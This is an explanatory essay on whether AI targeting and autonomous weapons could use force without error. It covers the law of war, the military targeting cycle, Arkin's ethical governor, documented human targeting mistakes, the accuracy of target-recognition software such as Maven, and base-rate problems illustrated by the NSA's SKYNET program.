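# Could an AI be trusted to use force against criminals and armies without error?

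## What would it mean for a machine to use force without error?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets, and an officer decides whether to strike. Militaries are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to both. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave themselves two more years, as Mother Jones reported in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

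Some people hope that machines will one day strike violent criminals and hostile armies without harming any innocent person. The weak form of this hope is that machines would make fewer wrongful strikes than people do, and the strong form is that they would make none. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who held something like the weak view in 2005: "Will they do a better job than humans? Yes." The following sections test both forms.

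The weak form compares error rates, so it can be true even if machines cause more wrongful strikes in total. Suppose that people choosing targets go wrong in 10 of every 100 strikes, and machines in 4. If the machines work so fast that an army carries out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrongful strikes rises from 10 to 40. The comparison also has to cover the same sort of target. A machine that shoots only at incoming missiles over open sea will probably have a cleaner record than a soldier searching a town, but that is little evidence of how the machine would do in the town.

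The strong form has to mean that the machine stops the people it ought to stop and harms nobody else. Otherwise a machine that never fires would qualify, and nobody who holds the hope wants that. The US military sets a lower standard. Its main policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to minimize failures, and defines "minimize" as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. The definition expressly rules out seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

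### One house, four errors

In a hypothetical war, an army's intelligence staff believe that the commander of an armed group's rocket crews sleeps in a two-storey house on the edge of a town. An officer orders a guided bomb dropped on the house at two in the morning. The strike can go wrong in four ways.

The bomb can miss. A fin jams, and it lands forty metres away, on the neighbours.

The staff can misidentify the target. The bomb might hit the intended house, but the man in bed there is a schoolteacher who bought the rocket commander's old phone.

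An attack can hit the right target and still do excessive harm to bystanders. The rocket commander is asleep upstairs, and fourteen people who fled fighting elsewhere are asleep on the ground floor. The army knows that his group has already replaced him, and killing him gains the army almost nothing.

Finally, a machine could flawlessly carry out an order that is itself wrong. The rocket commander is alone and the bomb kills only him, but the two sides had signed a ceasefire that took effect at midnight. The officer who ordered the strike knew this and wanted him dead anyway. An order can also be wrong because of a much earlier decision, as when a state had no right to start the war or a government put its critics on a list of violent criminals.

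People who praise "precision" weapons are usually talking about accuracy, which is measured by the distance between the intended point of impact and where the weapon lands. US targeting doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), ties precision-guided munitions to such a point, normally given as a measured position in three dimensions. In three of the four versions of the strike on the house, the weapon lands exactly on that point. Accuracy helps bystanders somewhat, because an army that trusts its bomb to land within a few metres can use a smaller one, but it doesn't establish who is in the bed.

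Official definitions of error can be narrow too. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. That covers the neighbours and the fourteen people on the ground floor. It should also cover the schoolteacher, although the officer did mean to hit that house and whoever was in that bed. It does not cover the killing after the ceasefire, because the officer intended it, so a weapon could be used for murder without any error being counted under this definition.

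### Three rules of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has three relevant rules: distinction, proportionality and precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes that law, lists them in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI.

Distinction means that attackers may target only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. A warship is a military object by nature, but a house becomes one only through how people use it or intend to use it.

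Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law sets no formula for weighing one against the other. Whether the attack was lawful depends on what was foreseeable beforehand, not on the outcome.

The duty of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, for instance by choosing a different weapon or time. The duty continues after the order is given, so an attacker who learns that the target is wrong has to call off the attack.

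None of the three rules promises what the strong form promises. Proportionality allows an army to kill civilians knowingly, so long as the number is not excessive for what it gains. If the rocket commander were about to fire on a city, and one neighbour slept within reach of the blast, many military lawyers would approve the strike. Precautions ask for what is feasible, so an officer who made every reasonable check and still killed the schoolteacher may have broken no rule. A machine could therefore obey the law of war in every strike it ever made and go on killing innocent people. The three rules also govern only how a side fights, and leave aside whether it should be fighting at all. (Police officers work under a stricter standard, which makes the hope harder to meet when the targets are criminals.)

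### Where each error enters

A strike comes late in a long process that armies call the targeting cycle. They gather intelligence, choose and check a target, strike it, and then assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the cycle into six phases, which can overlap.

In phase 1 the commander sets objectives and issues guidance on which targets come first, what counts as identifying a target, what subordinates may do to it and who may approve the action. Wrongful orders usually begin in this phase. Misidentification can too, since a commander who accepts possession of a phone as proof of identity has put the schoolteacher in danger before any analyst looks at the house.

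Phase 2 is target development. Analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems, such as the rocket crews and the people who supply them, and open an electronic folder on each person or place that might be worth attacking. If a target looks easy to mistake for something else, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, but does not have to ask or to follow their answer. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders about when it may fire). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

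Most of the opportunities for misidentification lie in phase 2. For example, an analyst might measure the position of the neighbours' roof by mistake, and the bomb would land precisely there. This would look like a miss from the street, but the error was in the aimpoint, so a better bomb would have hit the same roof.

In phase 3, staff match a weapon to the target, using models that predict the damage from the target's size and hardness, the altitude of release and the angle of fall. Trained analysts estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to people and things around the target. The Joint Chiefs caution that fairly small changes in circumstances can make these estimates inaccurate. If an estimate assumes that a house has one occupant, but fourteen more people have since moved in, the strike can cause excessive harm that nobody involved expected. The choice of weapon also determines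 how likely a miss is.

Phase 4 covers the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. Someone has to weigh the estimated harm against the expected gain, and may weigh them badly even when every estimate is correct. This phase is also a late chance to notice that a ceasefire has begun.

Phase 5 is detailed mission planning and the strike itself. Mechanical faults, weather or enemy jamming can make the strike miss. Facts can also go out of date, as when the rocket commander leaves at one o'clock and a cousin takes the bed.

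In phase 6, staff assess what the strike achieved. An error here hurts nobody immediately, but it carries over into the next round. If they record the dead schoolteacher as a dead rocket commander, they will not find out that phase 2 failed, and they may trust the same kind of phone evidence again.

The cycle can run slowly or quickly. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have planned for, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up or change during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. According to the doctrine, staff should apply the same general rigour to both, but they may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it.

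The 2018 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not release the revision. Bloomberg reporters saw it and described it in a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the report, the revision describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor.

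### Who selects the target

How much of the cycle a machine takes over depends on the kind of machine.

A remotely piloted weapon automates very little. The Department of Defense defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator actively controls without being physically on it. In the case of the house, a crew at a distant base would watch through a drone's camera, choose the roof and fire, so everything that could go wrong with a pilot in the cockpit could still go wrong.

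A decision-support system works mainly in phases 2 and 3. Software might search phone records and rank the house twelfth on a list of three hundred, and an officer would read the entry and decide. The weapon used can be an ordinary bomb. In its FAQ, the ICRC warns that such systems can be unreliable and that people can rely on them too much.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a nearly identical definition and explains the mechanism. Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals. Software or a simpler trigger compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and the weapon attacks when they match. The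 person who switched it on does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when or where. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an interview with its adviser Neil Davison, the ICRC points out that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

This definition does not require AI, and a landmine meets it. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the "standard view" and object that it is too broad, since it also covers missile interceptors that have been in service for decades. Its breadth is useful here because it focuses attention on who selects the target rather than on how clever the machine is.

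Some weapons are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful that a human selected those targets. The same drone can also be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on whether its users require it to wait for a person's consent.

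The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that decision-support software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The question is somewhat urgent because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

For the house on the edge of town, the practical difference is when identification happens. Suppose the army replaces the guided bomb with an autonomous drone and gives it the profile of a man of a certain height, carrying a phone with a certain signal. Nobody picks a house, and the matching that analysts did in phase 2 now happens in phase 5, after the last human decision. The ICRC concludes that a commander who uses such a weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole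 time it is active. Instead of being right about one house at two in the morning, the officer has to be right beforehand about every house in the town, for as long as the drone stays in the air.

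## Why might machines make fewer wrongful strikes than people?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made an influential early case between about 2007 and 2010 that robots would behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons for expecting this.

The strongest reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a driver reach under the seat may have a second to decide whether to shoot, and could die by waiting. A robot can wait to see what the driver pulls out, because if it is a gun, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

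Arkin also points out that a robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and that engineers can give it senses people lack, such as radar that works through walls. It could combine reports from many sensors and intelligence sources faster than any person. It also need not share the human tendency to interpret new information to fit existing expectations. Arkin calls this tendency "scenario fulfillment" and says it was a likely factor when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

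For evidence about people, Arkin relies heavily on a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq that the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as troops with low levels.

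The survey is decent evidence that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but weaker evidence about wrongful strikes, because it covered attitudes and abuses such as kicking. The people behind the mistaken strikes described below were mostly trying to hit the right target.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan also designed software to make a robot follow the rules. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block or change a proposal to fire.

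First, the robot's perception software puts each possible target into a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and assigns a number, λ, for how certain that classification is. Staff set a threshold, τ, before the mission. If λ is lower than τ, the robot is not allowed to fire, but it may try to raise λ by getting a better look. The governor then turns the available information into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".

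Next it checks those statements against two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and any prohibition that applies blocks the shot. Obligations are standing orders to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must also apply, so the robot does not attack even a lawful target unless its orders require it.

If the proposal passes both checks, the governor estimates collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon on board, searches the positions from which the robot could release it, rules out any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It then looks up the limit on that harm in a table, which grades the military need to destroy the target from 1 to 5. Grade 1 allows no collateral damage, grade 2 a low level, grades 3 and 4 a medium level, and grade 5 a high level. If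 the expected harm is over the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, the robot holds its fire and reports why.

The team built a prototype of this software but ran it only on a simulated drone, with invented figures for the weapons. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The governor blocks the strike because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejects every release point that would damage either building and selects one that spares both but may kill anyone in the taxi.

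Even a flawless governor would therefore fall short of the strong form of the hope, since the rules it enforces allow some civilian deaths.

The weak form has a problem at the first step, identifying the target. The designers assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately and attach a sensible λ to each, and Arkin lists this among the "daunting problems" still to solve. The perception software could mistake the schoolteacher who bought the rocket commander's old phone for the commander. If it gives that identification a λ of 0.97, and the threshold is 0.95, the governor will check the zone, the landmarks, the orders and the blast radius, and then approve killing the schoolteacher.

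### How people get it wrong

On August 29, 2021, during the US evacuation of Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and well over a hundred Afghans at the airport, and the military expected another attack. It had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, and drone operators followed one for about eight hours. They took the driver's errands and the containers he loaded as signs that he was preparing a bombing. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and the containers probably held water. The strike killed ten civilians: Ahmadi and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

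The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He noted that video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. He found no violation of the law of war, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

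The strike led the Biden administration to expand the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut their staff by roughly 90 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the team went from ten people to one.

The Kabul drone strike closely matches Arkin's description of scenario fulfilment, but his point about self-protection applies poorly to it because the car posed no danger to the drone's operators.

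Larry Lewis, who spent years analysing US operations, found that misidentification caused about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. His 2018 report for the research organization CNA doesn't give the number of incidents behind the estimate or the method for sorting them, so the estimate is rough.

Lewis's cases show how the errors happened. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The post had been attacked every day of the previous week. One of the four seemed to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. They were using metal sickles to gather grass for their animals, and had taken off their scarves to carry it. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17.

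Arkin's argument from self-protection works best when only the robot is in danger. A robot on its own might have waited, but one guarding the soldiers at the post would have faced much the same choice they did, because their safety was at stake.

In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts watching the video from elsewhere reported seeing children. They had no direct line to the troops, so their reports went through the drone crew. The crew gave the troops a more threatening account and did not pass on the warning about children. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped when the pilots saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which women typically wear there. Arkin's point about combining information looks stronger here, because the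 analysts' warning never reached the troops, but it was also a person looking out of a cockpit who realized that something was wrong.

Lewis also reports that, in the period he studied, drones in Afghanistan had a rate of civilian-casualty incidents ten times that of manned aircraft. This surprised people, because drones have excellent cameras, can watch for hours, carry fairly small weapons and put no pilot at risk, which are several of the advantages Arkin claims for robots. Lewis attributes the difference to how the military used drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and says the drones' reputation for precision lulled forces into sloppy procedures. The finding concerns one war and one period, and people controlled these drones, so it does not apply directly to autonomous weapons. It still gives reason to doubt that better sensors alone would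 prevent wrongful strikes, since in this case better equipment went together with more mistakes.

People can also improve. After an incident in May 2009 that killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures so that troops would have fewer decisions to make under pressure. Troops spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like, and planners positioned forces so that they would need heavy weapons less often. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, so a machine that outperforms the troops of 2008 might not outperform those of 2012. Lewis found no apparent harm to the force's missions or its own soldiers.

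### The missing error rate

Lewis's estimate is a share of casualties, not an error rate. If misidentification causes half of all civilian casualties, people might be choosing the wrong target in one strike out of ten or one out of a thousand. Comparing people with machines requires both the number of strikes that went wrong and the total number of strikes.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to find out both for part of the air war against Islamic State. For *The Uncounted*, which The New York Times Magazine published in 2017, they visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They interviewed survivors, witnesses and local officials, photographed bomb fragments and studied satellite images. They also gave the coalition the coordinates of 103 strikes in three areas and asked which it had carried out.

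"The Uncounted", a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation of coalition airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq, found that one in five of the strikes it identified had killed civilians. The coalition's own figure for Iraq was about one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was more than 31 times the official one. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters could find no Islamic State target nearby.

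Three areas may not be typical of a whole war, and the absence of a visible target months later does not prove that there never was one. Still, a gap of that size is hard to explain by sampling alone. To improve on the official figure, a machine would have to kill civilians in fewer than one strike in 157, while one strike in six would be enough to improve on the field figure. If the same military counted the machine's errors in the same way, it would probably miss most of those too.

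### Can anyone compare the two?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes the most detailed recent argument that machines will come to target more accurately than people. He thinks that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and stays calm. Human Rights Watch, for example, described a frightened mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a person would understand the scene, while an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller accepts that human understanding could matter here if the toys look real. He then makes the example more realistic by supposing that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, that there is fighting all around,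 and that the boys are fifteen.

Psychologists have found similar errors in much calmer settings. In one experiment that Heller cites, Kevin Fleming and colleagues showed US military cadets a series of faces and then brief glimpses of men holding guns or ordinary objects such as drills. The cadets had to decide quickly whether to shoot, and they mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional dress.

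Heller's case for the machine rests largely on the claim that telling lawful targets from unlawful ones usually depends on things an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and a soldier who raises his hands or waves a white flag has surrendered even if the enemy suspects a trick. Recognizing a uniform or a raised hand means classifying objects and movements, which computers do increasingly well. Heller cites a commercial system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 per cent accuracy, roughly as well as people. That result is only loosely relevant to a battlefield, where people may be trying to hide or may not wear uniforms.

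He also counts a weapon's accuracy as an advantage and mentions *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which a palm-sized drone kills a man with three grams of explosive and harms nobody else. Such a drone would have spared the fourteen people sleeping under the rocket commander, but it would not have spared the schoolteacher.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo objects to comparing people with machines as if they were alternatives. She argues that most militaries plan to combine the two, so people and machines will produce errors together. Programmers and analysts build their assumptions into the software, which then influences the decisions of the officers who use it. If analysts believe that people who often change phone numbers are likely to be fighters, a program built on that belief will apply it to everyone it examines. Anger and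 fatigue won't affect the program, but it will repeatedly misidentify civilians who change numbers often.

Bo also doubts that anyone has the data to compare machines' errors with people's. Good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, states have not agreed on how many errors are too many, and a system's score on one set of test data may not predict how it performs in the next war. Elke Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, make a similar complaint about limited and sometimes synthetic data.

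Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that soldiers, like machines, can't be trained for every situation they will meet. Exercises also can't expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death, whereas a machine feels no fear and can practise far more situations. He insists that whether machines do better is an empirical question, and that the answer will vary. He thinks they may soon do better in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities this could take decades or never happen. His 2023 article was less cautious and expected accurate weapons to gain a significant advantage in urban combat eventually. He puts the burden of proof on any state that wants to use the weapon.

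Bo is right that comparing the error rates of people and programs working separately can mislead, because those rates don't determine how well the two will do together. Suppose that officers working alone pick the wrong target in 8 cases out of 100, and a program working alone does so in 12. If the officers review the program's choices and catch two-thirds of its mistakes, only 4 get through, fewer than either would make alone. If they approve whatever it proposes, all 12 get through, and the army would have done better without the program.

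Despite her objection, investigators could still compare whole units, some with the software and some without, on similar targets in similar places, and count how often each kills civilians or hits the wrong person. This would show which arrangement harms fewer people, but not whether a person or the software made a given mistake, which matters for deciding whom to blame. The comparison would be hard to do well because commanders would probably send the new system on different missions from the old one, and the counting would need people on the ground, as Khan and Gopal's work suggests.

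Until somebody does this, the human record supports only part of Arkin's and Heller's case. People often misidentify targets, sometimes after hours of watching with good cameras, so there is plenty of room for a machine to do better, but the record can't show that one would. A weapon that killed civilians in one strike out of three would be even worse than the air force that Khan and Gopal investigated. In a 2018 report for CNA, Lewis asked states to compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. Years later, Bo was still pointing out the lack of figures for human error.

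## How accurate is automated target recognition?

Automated target recognition is software that finds objects in images and gives them labels such as "tank", "truck" or "person". The best-known American version came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the labels now feed into the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that Palantir makes for the US military. An analyst watching a live drone feed sees a yellow box around each possible target.

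A few accuracy figures for automated target recognition software are public. They show poor accuracy, but they are old, and a single percentage can mean several different things.

### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point. An image classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the later ones to combinations of patterns, such as a turret or a row of wheels. The last layer produces a score for each label on the classifier's list. Developers feed in thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the multipliers little by little until the right label usually gets the highest score.

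A formula called softmax commonly turns the scores into percentages. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, and e is about 2.718, then

confidence in label 1 = e^z₁ ÷ (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

Suppose a classifier has three labels and scores a picture 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". Raising e to the power of each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The classifier's confidence in "tank" is therefore 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or about 94 per cent.

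A classifier calculates a score of 94 per cent for "tank" by dividing 100 per cent among the labels on its list, so the score is not necessarily the chance that the object is a tank. If the picture shows a combine harvester and the only labels are tank, truck and bus, the classifier still has to divide 100 per cent among those three, and "tank" may well score highest. Developers can add a label for "none of these", but the classifier has to learn that label from examples too, and it covers a great many kinds of object.

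A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Engineers can check this on test pictures and correct the percentages if they are off. But the check only applies to pictures like those in the test, and pictures taken in a war tend to be different.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment with an automated targeting program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. Simpson found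 the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data.

This weakens any safeguard that relies on the machine's own confidence. Arkin's ethical governor withholds fire when the classifier's certainty is below a threshold, and it would probably have accepted many of those wrong labels. People who read the confidence score on a screen have the same difficulty. Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that analysts have little official guidance on how to handle these scores. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's image-recognition models.

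The experiment tested one early program on one change of angle, so the 25 per cent figure is weak evidence about other systems. The shortage of training images behind the failure affects other systems too. Self-driving-car companies can fix a similar weakness by filming more streets, but it is much harder to film Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Developers increasingly supplement real images with artificial ones made from them, which help only to the extent that they resemble the enemy's equipment.

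Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that some error is unavoidable because AI targeting models work by statistical inference. That is a fair objection to a promise of zero errors, but the error rate could still be one in three or one in a million.

### Maven's record

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Air Force Times was still citing these numbers in 2026.

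The percentages reported for Maven don't mean that it would get four strikes in ten wrong, because they don't separate two kinds of mistake. A recognition program can miss a tank, or it can label something else, such as a tractor, as a tank, which is a false positive. A program that finds 60 of 100 tanks and has no false positives is harmless to farmers. One that finds all 100 tanks but also labels 67 tractors as tanks is dangerous, although about 60 per cent of its labels are right. The percentages also measure the software's output before a person has checked it, whereas the Pentagon's practice is to have analysts check the labels.

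How the software compares with people is uncertain too. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the project's staff struggled to measure accuracy partly because they had no baseline for how well people did the same work. They also thought the comparison was unfair, since the software could scan areas far too large for any team of analysts and leave people to check what it found.

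Manson explains why the scores vary so much. Most of the early training video came from drones over the Middle East. When the military tried the algorithms in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognize tanks, to tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, or to pick out objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores began to recover after staff collected new satellite pictures, including images of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the algorithms.

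The software can adapt, but it may perform worst in the opening days of a war in a new place. Labelling training pictures is also slow and dull. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, some of whom got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Even a weak recognizer can be useful to people who check its output. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. During one live raid, however, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. An analyst who has time to look can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. If nobody looks, or if the software controls a weapon that fires by itself, a false alarm could kill a bystander.

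No accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public, though officials have published figures for its speed and use. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports a speech in which NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that Maven's imagery tool had 20,000 active users and had cut one targeting cell's work from hours to minutes in an exercise. He added that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, or one every 3.6 seconds. The agency probably has newer accuracy figures, because it runs an accreditation scheme for imagery models that covers accuracy and reliability, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

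People who know target recognition software disagree about how good it has become. Pierson calls computer vision mature and blames the military's institutions for its slow spread, but gives no error rate. Pierson also makes an exception to that maturity for targeting, which needs finer labels than ordinary analysis. An analyst studying troop movements may only need to know that something is a tank, but a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, and good pictures labelled by tank model are hard to get.

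Manson is more pessimistic than Pierson about recognition software that has to run on the weapon itself. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones under development. A 2025 demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs showed that an algorithm could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but a drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera can make it lose track. The two accounts are compatible because Pierson writes mostly about satellite and aircraft imagery that analysts study on the ground.

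Computer vision has improved quickly, so Maven is probably more accurate today than the 2024 figures indicate. Outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether the improvement holds in snow.

### Why a good classifier can produce a bad list

Suppose an army wants to find the fighters among 1,000,000 adults in a region, and 10,000 of them are fighters, a base rate of 1 per cent. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of everybody else, which comes to 9,000 fighters and 49,500 other people. Only about 15 per cent of the people on its list are therefore fighters, although most people would guess that a person on the list is very likely to be one.

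The classifier lists 9,000 of the 10,000 fighters. It also lists 5 per cent of the 990,000 civilians, which is 49,500 people. Only about 15 per cent of the 58,500 people listed are fighters. The classifier is good at telling the two groups apart, but there are so many more civilians that even a small share of them outnumbers the fighters.

If b is the base rate, s the share of fighters the classifier finds, and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags (its false positive rate), then

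share of the list that is right = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies the formula to four cases, each with 1,000,000 people and a classifier that finds 90 per cent of fighters.

| Fighters in the population | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
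| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 500,000 | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Cutting the false positive rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes the list about 90 per cent right, though it still includes 990 civilians. If fighters are ten times rarer, most of the people the improved classifier lists are civilians. In the last row, the original, mediocre classifier does very well because half the people it examines are fighters.

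So nobody can say how reliable a classifier's list will be without knowing where the army intends to use it. This also helps explain why planners are readier to accept autonomous weapons at sea. Manson told Bateman that planners imagine declaring a section of the Pacific a war zone, giving merchant ships time to leave, and treating what remains as hostile. With almost no civilians left in the area, even a weapon with a crude classifier would rarely hit one. The argument depends on the civilians having left, and fishing crews don't always hear the warning. In a town of 50,000 people with 50 fighters, the same classifier would be useless.

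An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Journalists reported a rate of 10 per cent for Lavender, an Israeli program for listing suspected fighters. That could mean that a tenth of the people on its list were not fighters, or that it wrongly listed a tenth of all civilians in Gaza, which would be far more people.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a search of this kind on phone records from Pakistan, looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders. Its analysts described the search in *SKYNET* (2012), a set of secret slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015.

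The analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers. They measured about 80 features of how a phone was used, such as how often it travelled and how many calls it received, and trained a program to find phones with similar patterns. To test the program, they trained it on six of the couriers and checked whether it would pick out the seventh, repeating this for each courier. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones drawn at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

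When the analysts let the program miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. They then added training examples by collecting phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

These rates are tiny, but the NSA ran the program on about 55 million phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that 0.18 per cent of 55 million is about 99,000 people, but the slides count phone identifiers rather than people, and one person can have several. At the lower rate, about 4,400 phones would be wrongly flagged.

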